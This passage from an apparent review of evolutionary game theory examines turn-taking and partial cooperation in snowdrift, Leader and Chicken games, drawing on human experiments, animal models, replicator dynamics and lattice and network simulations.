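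But in Leader, unlike in Route Choice, players can get stuck in permanent roles. In Route Choice, a player who always gets the side road can return to the freeway and get 0 instead of −100, so permanent roles are unstable. In Leader, permanent roles are an equilibrium, and at R = 1 the player who always cooperates alone loses 2 points in every round they protest by defecting. The route-choice experiment could not show whether people accept such an arrangement, because it is not an equilibrium under that game's payoffs.

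People seem willing to give up earnings to avoid unequal treatment. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer program. Some faced a generous program and others an "extortionate" one, which took the larger share of any gains from cooperation. Against both, people would have earned most by cooperating in every round. At the start, they cooperated about 31% of the time. By the end, those facing the generous program cooperated 85% of the time and those facing the extortionate one only 33%. The difference disappeared when people knew they were playing a computer. If players react the same way to fixed roles in Leader, they should get stuck in them less often than selfish learners do, but we can't estimate how much less often from a prisoner's dilemma.

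### Snowdrift, Chicken and Battle of the Sexes

The experiments closest to Leader use Battle of the Sexes. In both games, the payoff ordering guarantees that S + T exceeds 2R, and there are two equilibria with unequal payoffs. When people play Battle of the Sexes repeatedly, pairs often learn to alternate between the equilibria, while others settle on one. In 2003, Doron Sonsino and Julia Sirota studied versions in which the two players had different payoffs, and found that the proportions of pairs doing each varied considerably with the payoffs. People therefore show both patterns found in the simulations, and S + T > 2R alone doesn't determine how common each will be.

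The evolutionary model in Prisbrey (1993), *A Bounded Rationality, Evolutionary Model for Behavior in Two Person Reciprocity Games*, has a unique equilibrium in which turn-taking coexists with one-shot equilibrium play and behaviour that makes no sense in terms of payoffs. This mixture roughly matches what people did in experiments.

The snowdrift experiments mentioned so far provide no test of turn-taking above the line. The table compares them with Route Choice.

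| Experiment | T, R, S, P | S + T | Twice the better matching payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helbing and colleagues, Route Choice | 300, −200, −100, 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Kümmerli and colleagues, snowdrift | 300, 200, 100, 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Bone and colleagues, Chicken | 17, 14, 11, 2 | 28 | 28 |
| Duffy and Feltovich, Chicken | 9, 7, 3, 0 | 12 | 14 |

In the games of Kümmerli and Bone, players could gain nothing by taking turns instead of both cooperating. In Duffy and Feltovich's game, taking turns would have earned players less, and they had no lasting partner to take turns with because they kept changing opponents. A high rate of mutual cooperation in any of these three games would be consistent with the prediction, but also with the simpler idea that people like to cooperate. The snowdrift game with R = 2.25 separates the two ideas because its players earn more if they cooperate less.

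None of these experiments uses Leader either. The nearest is a 1997 experiment by Gary Bornstein and colleagues, which Stark cites on turn-taking. They called their game Chicken, but it is closer to a best-shot game, in which the larger contribution alone determines the benefit. A best-shot game with two players who either contribute or don't is the volunteer's dilemma, which lies on the border between snowdrift and Leader.

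Other experiments use games where one action is dominant, as it is in Route Choice. In *Which way to cooperate*, two players each decide whether to enter a market. Entering is always better for the individual, and both entering gives a larger total than both staying out, but the total is largest when exactly one enters. The players' gains from entering vary, and each player knows only their own. Many players took turns entering. The total would be larger if the player with less to gain stayed out each time, but taking turns doesn't require either player to know or reveal those gains.

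As in the turn-taking dilemma, a known final round should make turn-taking impossible in these games if everyone is selfish. Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015), in *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games*, studied this case with two such games, one with low conflict and one with high conflict, and a game about dividing something up. They ran each game with and without letting the players talk. Their theory assumes that some people are cooperative, some competitive and some self-seeking, so they expected that turn-taking could appear in all three games. A cooperative player who keeps taking turns near the end gives even a self-seeking partner a reason to take turns earlier.

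### Animals

Animals face similar conflicts when they repeatedly compete for the same food or share the same duties. *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict* (Franz, van der Post and colleagues, 2011) models pairs of animals that can take turns getting a resource instead of fighting over it each time. In the simulations, an inherited factor determines how an animal adjusts after a contest. One animal becomes permanently dominant over the other if this factor evolves to be positive, and the two swap roles if it evolves to be negative.

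Franz and colleagues find that evolution can lead to either result when the resource has little value. The same two patterns appear among learners in snowdrift and Hero. In both cases, the payoffs alone don't determine which one emerges.

Parents raising young together are another case. *Conditional Cooperation and Turn-Taking in Parental Care* (2019) explains that the burden of care falls on the parent that provides it, while both parents benefit if the offspring survive. Each would therefore prefer the other to do more. If a parent would rather feed the young alone than let them starve, the conflict resembles snowdrift, and alternating feeding visits is one way to divide the work. But alternation doesn't show that S + T exceeds 2R. Showing that would require comparing how the young and both parents fare when the parents feed them together with how they fare when only one does.

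## What happens in populations and on networks?

When members of a large population meet at random, selection in snowdrift and Leader maintains a mix of cooperators and defectors, but not in the proportions that give the highest average payoff. Much better arrangements are possible when members interact only with fixed neighbours, such as a lattice on which cooperators have only defecting neighbours. Whether such an arrangement lasts depends largely on how members revise their choices, because copying a more successful neighbour can destroy it.

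### Random pairing

Suppose each member of a large population always cooperates or always defects, and members meet in random pairs. Under the replicator equation, the type that earns more becomes more common.

In Leader at R = 1, if a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 2 − x on average and defectors earn 3x. When a quarter of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 1.75 and defectors 0.75, so cooperation spreads. When three quarters cooperate, cooperators earn 1.25 and defectors 2.25, so cooperation declines. Any population that starts with both types settles at half cooperators. This share matches the probability of cooperating in the one-shot mixed equilibrium, although no individual randomises. At R = 2.25 the stable share is 8/11, which again matches the mixed equilibrium.

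Selection stops at this point because both types earn the same, but a different mixture might give a higher average payoff. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* (Arefin, Kabir and colleagues, 2020) measures this shortfall as the social efficiency deficit, which is the average payoff at the best mixture minus the average payoff at the evolutionary equilibrium.

Their Chicken game has T = R + Δ, S = Δ and P = 0, with Δ > 0. In equilibrium, half the population cooperates, whatever R and Δ are, and the average payoff is (R + Δ)/2. If R is at least 2Δ, full cooperation gives the highest average payoff, and the deficit is (R − Δ)/2. If R is below 2Δ, then S + T exceeds 2R and a mixture with some defectors does better. The best mixture has an average payoff of (R + 2Δ)²/(8Δ), so the deficit is R²/(8Δ).

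Setting R = 1 and Δ = 2 gives the Leader game of the running example. The population averages 1.5, the best mixture would average 1.5625, and the deficit is 1/16. Arefin and colleagues describe their game by the ordering T > R > S > P, which requires Δ to be below R, but the formulas hold for Leader too. For any snowdrift or Leader game with S + T > 2R, the same calculation gives a deficit of

(T − S)²/(4(S + T − R − P)),

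which is about 0.09 at R = 2.25.

These deficits are small because people in the best mixture are still paired at random. In Leader, the population's average is one point below the 2.5 it would earn if every pair had exactly one cooperator. This gap is 16 times as large as the deficit.

Arefin and colleagues advise policymakers to increase the deficit, arguing that a larger deficit puts more pressure on a society to change. They add that small changes to the payoffs cannot move a population from the equilibrium to the optimum in their Chicken game, and that the move requires a new rule, such as repeated interaction. In Leader, a rule that assigns roles would help far more than one that only changes how many people cooperate.

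### Snowdrift on a lattice

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players of the prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice, where each played only with neighbours. Cooperators survived by forming clusters, although they would have died out under random pairing. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli studied the snowdrift game on a lattice in 2004 and found that the lattice often reduces cooperation.

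In one lattice model, a player compares payoffs with a randomly chosen neighbour. If the neighbour earned more, the player may copy that neighbour's action, with a probability proportional to the difference. When players are paired at random instead, this rule leads to the replicator equation, and the share of cooperators settles at 1 − r, where r is the cost-to-benefit ratio c/(2b − c). According to a later review by Doebeli and Hauert, more players cooperated on the lattice than under random pairing when r was very small. Fewer did at moderate values, and cooperators died out at high values. The result held for several neighbourhood sizes.

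The shape of the clusters explains the difference from the prisoner's dilemma. In snowdrift, the best choice is the opposite of what one's neighbours do, so cooperators form thin branches instead of compact blocks. EvoLudo describes how a solid stripe of cooperators breaks up. Its straight border advances at first but becomes uneven as a result, and defectors then enter the stripe.

An example with b = 3 and c = 2 shows why. T, R, S and P are then 3, 2, 1 and 0, and r is 0.5. Each player has four neighbours. A cooperator on a straight border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 7, while the defector opposite earns 3, so the defector may become a cooperator. But the new cooperator has three defecting neighbours and earns 5. The defectors on either side of it now have two cooperating neighbours each and earn 6, so it may become a defector again if they compete for its place. A lone cooperator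 among defectors earns 4 and its neighbours earn 3 each, so scattered cooperators can survive.

At the lower cost of c = 1 (the running example, with R = 2.5), the new cooperator earns 8.5 and the defectors beside it still earn 6. The border can then advance more easily, which fits the finding that a lattice helps cooperation when r is small.

Hauert and Doebeli used the textbook payoffs, so S + T equals 2R at every value of r, and a pair earns less only when both players defect. A fall in the share of cooperators therefore lowers the average payoff only if it creates more pairs of defectors. Thin branches of cooperators could have many defectors as neighbors, which would prevent much of the loss. Once cooperators have died out, though, every pair earns 2P, so the average payoff does fall.

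### Does the lattice reduce cooperation?

Even the conclusion about the share of cooperators depends on what one compares the lattice with. Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, point out that a lattice changes two things. It lets players form clusters, and it makes them play against their rivals, the neighbours with whom they compare payoffs. In the usual model of random pairing, rivals don't play each other. The second change hurts cooperators, because a cooperator who plays a defecting rival gets S while the rival gets T.

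Hauert and Miękisz therefore calculate what happens under random pairing if one of each player's k partners is always the rival. For any snowdrift or Leader game in which both types still coexist, the stable share of cooperators falls by

(T − S)/((k − 1)(S + T − R − P)).

With four partners, the share of cooperators drops from 80% to 67% at R = 2.5, and from 50% to 42% in Leader at R = 1. For the textbook payoffs, cooperators disappear when r exceeds 0.6, although the usual formula gives 40% at r = 0.6. On a lattice of 100 by 100 players, cooperators were more common than this adjusted formula predicts, so clustering itself helped them.

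Both comparisons are legitimate. The original one shows what happens when a population that mixed freely starts to play and copy locally, while the adjusted one isolates the effect of clustering.

The order of births and deaths matters for the same reason. If a player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty site, the competitors usually haven't just played each other. With this order, Hauert and Miękisz found more cooperators on the lattice even by the usual comparison. *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (Hauert, 2006) gives the same explanation for why this order favours cooperators. It also varies the value of each further contribution, and finds that in snowdrift-type games a lattice can increase cooperation but often reduces it.

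### A checkerboard in Leader

All of these lattices could have had fewer pairs with matching actions. If cooperators occupy the white squares of a checkerboard and defectors the black ones, and everyone plays with the four players on adjoining squares, every link joins a cooperator to a defector. Each linked pair then earns a total of S + T, which is 5 in the running example. Under full cooperation, each pair would earn only 2, because R = 1.

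Each cooperator earns 4S = 8 and would earn nothing by defecting. Each defector earns 4T = 12 and would earn 4R = 4 by cooperating. Every choice is a best reply, so the checkerboard is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium in every snowdrift game, although at R = 2.75 full cooperation would give a higher total payoff, at 5.5 per link.

The pattern is fragile because cooperators earn less than all their neighbours. A cooperator who copies successful neighbours will be tempted to defect, because comparing payoffs doesn't reveal that those neighbours do well only because the cooperator cooperates. If everyone simultaneously copies the neighbour with the highest payoff, as in Nowak and May's model, all the cooperators become defectors in one step. Everyone then earns nothing, and no cooperators remain to show that cooperating would earn more.

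Other copying rules damage the pattern more slowly. *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) uses a rule in which a player copies a higher-earning neighbour with probability equal to the payoff difference divided by a constant. For this game the constant is 12, so a cooperator who revises copies a defecting neighbour with probability (12 − 8)/12 = 1/3. The new defector earns nothing and has no cooperating neighbour to copy, so it can't immediately switch back. Its neighbours' payoffs drop from 12 to 9, which is still more than the 8 that cooperators earn, so the remaining cooperators may still copy them. A defector has a reason to copy a cooperator only after losing two cooperating neighbours, which reduces its payoff to 6.

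If players chose best replies instead of copying a more successful neighbour, the new defector would go back to cooperating because its four neighbours all defect. Its payoff would rise from 0 to 8. Alternatively, if everyone swapped roles each round, each player would average 10 a round. Nobody would then have a more successful neighbour to copy, as long as players compared their payoffs over two rounds.

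### Copying or replying

Much of the disagreement about snowdrift on lattices comes from the rule by which players copy their neighbours. Timothy Killingback and Doebeli reported in the 1990s that lattices promote cooperation in this kind of game, which seems to contradict the 2004 result. According to *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008), the results differ because players in the earlier study copied their best neighbour, while those in the later one copied a neighbour with a probability proportional to the payoff difference.

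In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues used best replies, in which players assume that their neighbours will repeat their last actions. A player who would do better with the other action switches to it with probability p in the next round. If everyone always switched at once, the population could alternate between full cooperation and full defection. Roca and colleagues reproduced this study and the 2004 one, using eight neighbours and equal numbers of cooperators and defectors at the start. With best replies, cooperation survived even when r was close to 1. There were more cooperators than with random pairing at high r, and fewer at low r.

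Counting neighbours explains this pattern. A player's best reply is to cooperate if the share of cooperating neighbours is below the mixed-equilibrium probability of cooperation, which is 1 − r in the textbook game. When r is above 7/8, a player with eight neighbours cooperates only if none of them does. If nobody wants to switch, every defector must have at least one cooperating neighbour. Since each cooperator has only eight neighbours, at least one player in nine must cooperate, however close r is to 1. By the same argument, at least one player in nine must defect when r is below 1/8, even though random pairing would leave almost no defectors as r approaches zero.

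Roca and colleagues then varied S and T separately, with R = 1 and P = 0. Proportional copying on the lattice reduced average cooperation across the snowdrift region. With best replies, this average was the same as under random pairing, and the type of network made almost no difference in any of their games when half the players cooperated at the start. *Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma* (2023) reports a similar contrast in a game with a third strategy. Players who copied did worse on a lattice than under random pairing, and best replies removed this disadvantage.

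Players who choose best replies can earn more than randomly paired players even when the share of cooperators is the same, because more of their links may join a cooperator to a defector. But best replies don't guarantee a perfect checkerboard. Suppose two parts of a lattice form checkerboards that don't line up where they meet. Along a straight border, each player has one neighbour with the same action and three with the opposite action. In Leader at R = 1, a player's best reply is to cooperate if fewer than two of its four neighbours do, and to defect if more than two do. No player on the border gains by switching, so the mismatch remains, and the two players on each link across it earn a total of 2 or 0 instead of 5.

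The closest published result to a checkerboard comes from Szolnoki and Chen (2018), in *Competition and partnership between conformity and payoff-based imitations in social dilemmas*. In their model, some players copy neighbours who earn more, and others follow the majority of their neighbours. Players can also adopt a neighbour's learning rule. When S or T is high, only the players who copy higher earners remain. Cooperators and defectors then coexist in a "role-separating way", with the highest total payoff for the population.

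Szolnoki and Chen show lattices for three snowdrift games with R = 1, T = 1.5 and S = 0.65, 0.75 or 0.82, all of which satisfy S + T > 2R. As S rose, areas of role separation grew, and areas where everyone followed the majority and cooperated shrank. So copying doesn't always destroy role separation. But the separation can't have been perfect. On a checkerboard with S = 0.82, cooperators would earn 3.28 and their neighbours 6, and under the paper's rule a cooperator would almost certainly copy a neighbour who earned that much more. The total payoff must therefore have been lower than on a checkerboard.

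### A lattice with memory

Players in these models take the same action towards every neighbour. *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity* (Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues, 2013) lets them treat each neighbour differently. A strategy sets the probability of cooperating with a neighbour who cooperated last time and the probability of cooperating with one who defected. The 10,000 players occupy a 100-by-100 lattice, each with four neighbours. Players compare payoffs with a neighbour when deciding whether to copy its strategy, with some random noise in the decision. Each run lasts 200,000 steps, and the results are averages over the last 2,000 steps of up to 100 runs.

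In the prisoner's dilemma, nearly everyone came to cooperate, even when the temptation to defect was strong. In snowdrift games with S + T > 2R, cooperation remained incomplete and the average payoff was higher than under full cooperation. Miyaji and colleagues call this "ST-reciprocity", another name for turn-taking.

Their results do not show that the players took turns. The simulation's average payoff was close to the highest that players can reach when each cooperates independently with the same probability. With T = 2, R = S = 1 and P = 0, on the border between snowdrift and Leader, that maximum is a total of 4.5 from four neighbours, reached at 75% cooperation. Full cooperation gives 4, as does the stable mixture under random pairing. If every pair took turns, each player would average 6.

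| | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect | Payoff from four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choices, 75% cooperation | 56.25% | 37.5% | 6.25% | 4.5 |
| Every pair takes turns | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6 |

Any population in this game with 75% cooperation and an average payoff of 4.5 must have the outcomes in the first row, whether or not its players randomise. The two players in a pair make different choices in three rounds out of eight. Some pairs might swap roles in those rounds, as Tit for Tat does with its suspicious variant in Ramazi and Cao's model, while others might keep the same roles or choose at random. The cooperation rates and average payoffs reported in the paper cannot distinguish these possibilities, but they do show that most pairs were not taking turns all the time.

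Miyaji and colleagues found similar results on random networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Adding neighbours reduced both cooperation and average payoffs. In all their games, S is at most R, so the study does not cover the Leader game.

### Networks with triangles

In a checkerboard pattern, every link joins players who act differently, because the squares divide into two groups with no links inside either group. Three players who are all neighbours can't be divided this way. If each must choose the same action towards both neighbours, at least two of them will act alike, so at most two of the three links can join players who act differently.

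| Number of cooperators in the triangle | Total payoff at R = 2.75 | Total payoff at R = 2.25 | Total payoff at R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.5 | 13.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Leader at R = 1, the best total is 12, with one defector earning 6 and two cooperators earning 3 each. If all three links could be one-sided, the total would be 15. A cooperator who switched to defecting would still earn 3, since the gain against the other cooperator would equal the loss against the defector. Having two defectors and one cooperator is therefore also an equilibrium, although the total is only 10.

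Players who can treat their neighbours differently avoid this limit. If each defects against the player on their left and cooperates with the player on their right, every link pairs a defector with a cooperator and everyone earns T + S = 5. If they must use the same action for both neighbours, they can take turns being the lone defector and earn an average of 4 each.

The same limit applies to any network that contains a loop with an odd number of players. One example is the lattice with eight neighbours, where players on diagonally adjoining squares also play each other. In Leader at R = 1, the best arrangement on this lattice is alternating rows of cooperators and defectors, which makes three quarters of the links one-sided and gives an average total payoff of 4 per link.

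A network can limit how much players gain from one-sided cooperation, but it doesn't change when full cooperation is best. If everyone cooperates and one player switches to defection, the total payoff on each of that player's links changes from 2R to S + T. On any network, full cooperation therefore gives the largest total payoff if and only if 2R is at least S + T.

### Mixtures where defection is dominant

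In the snowdrift and Leader games, cooperators and defectors coexist under random pairing. In Stark's three partial cooperation dilemmas, defectors take over under random pairing, although some mixture would have a higher average payoff. Stark asks whether kin selection, group selection or network structure could prevent this. Each mechanism changes the effective payoffs, and cooperators and defectors then coexist if each can spread when rare.

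| | Turn-taking dilemma | Deadlock, S + T > 2P | Route Choice, S + T > 2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Group selection | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Network structure | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |

Kin selection makes a relative's payoff count towards one's own, weighted by relatedness. In the turn-taking dilemma, a mixture is stable when

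(P − S)/(T − P) < relatedness < (T − R)/(R − S).

With Neill's product-release payoffs (T = 7, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the lower limit is 1/6 and the upper limit is above 1, so any relatedness above 1/6 produces a stable mixture. That mixture need not be the best one. At a relatedness of 1/2, 44% of the population cooperates, while the best share is 83%. The two shares are equal only at a relatedness of 1, when each player gives the other's payoff the same weight as their own.

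In the group-selection model, there are m groups of n players each. For the turn-taking dilemma, the fraction m/(m + n) must lie between (P − S)/(R − S) and (T − R)/(T − P). With Neill's payoffs and groups of ten, this requires more than five but fewer than 20 groups. Defectors take over if there are too few groups, and cooperators take over if there are too many. In Deadlock and Route Choice, a group of cooperators does worse than a group of defectors, so competition between groups favours defectors.

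For networks, Stark adds an amount H to a lone cooperator's payoff and subtracts it from a lone defector's. If each player has k neighbours, where k is above 2,

H = [(k + 1)(R − P) + S − T]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

A mixture is stable when H lies between P − S and T − R. In the turn-taking dilemma, this happens only for some payoffs and numbers of neighbours. With T = 5, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −0.5, a mixture is stable with three neighbours but not with four. With Neill's payoffs, it isn't stable with any number of neighbours.

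Stark claims in the discussion that only kin selection can maintain partial cooperation, but these conditions don't support so general a claim. It is true of Deadlock and Route Choice, but in some turn-taking dilemmas group selection and networks can also maintain partial cooperation. The network formula assumes weak selection, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect reproduction, so it doesn't predict what happens when players always copy the most successful neighbour.

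The same formula shows that a network can produce too much cooperation. In snowdrift at R = 2.25 with four neighbours, H is 1.025, more than the 0.75 a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. Cooperators therefore take over, and everyone averages 2.25 per link. This is better than the 2.18 from random pairing but worse than the 2.5 from a checkerboard, where only half the players cooperate.

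### Counting cooperators

Many network studies measure success by the share of players who cooperate. When S + T exceeds 2R, a higher share can mean a lower payoff, and populations with the same share can have very different payoffs. The table gives the average payoff per link on a large lattice where each player has four neighbours.

| Arrangement | Cooperators | One-sided links | R = 2.75 | R = 2.25 | R = 1 |
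|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 100% | 0% | 2.75 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Checkerboard | 50% | 100% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Half cooperate, placed at random | 50% | 50% | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.5 |
| Half cooperate, in one solid block | 50% | Almost none | 1.38 | 1.13 | 0.5 |

Let x be the share of cooperators and a the share of links that are one-sided. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the average payoff per link is

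xR + (1 − x)P + (a/2)(S + T − R − P).

The last bracket is positive in every snowdrift and Leader game, so for a given share of cooperators, the average payoff rises with the number of one-sided links. This is true even at R = 2.75, where full cooperation is best. Compact clusters help cooperators survive in the prisoner's dilemma, but here they lower the average payoff for a given share of cooperators because they leave fewer one-sided links.

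In studies that use the textbook payoffs, the share of cooperators is less misleading because adding a cooperator never reduces the total payoff on a link. Iyer and Killingback combine the levels of cooperation at different costs into a single "cooperation index" for each network. *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han, 2025) measures how common each strategy is on lattices with uninhabitable sites. Players can cooperate with everyone, with nobody, only with players who share a visible trait, or only with those who don't. Unconditional cooperation did best when r was low, traits were diverse and the empty sites were not too clustered. In the snowdrift games of both studies, S + T equals 2R, so changing a link from one-sided to mutual cooperation would raise the measure of success without changing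 the total payoff.

The problem is more serious for averages over many games. Roca and colleagues summarise each region of their map by its average share of cooperators. In half of their snowdrift region, S + T exceeds 2R, so players could earn more with some defectors among them, yet the region would score highest if everyone cooperated. A study would also have to report average payoffs or the share of one-sided links to show whether a network helps players in those games. It would need to follow the same pairs from one round to the next to show whether they take turns.
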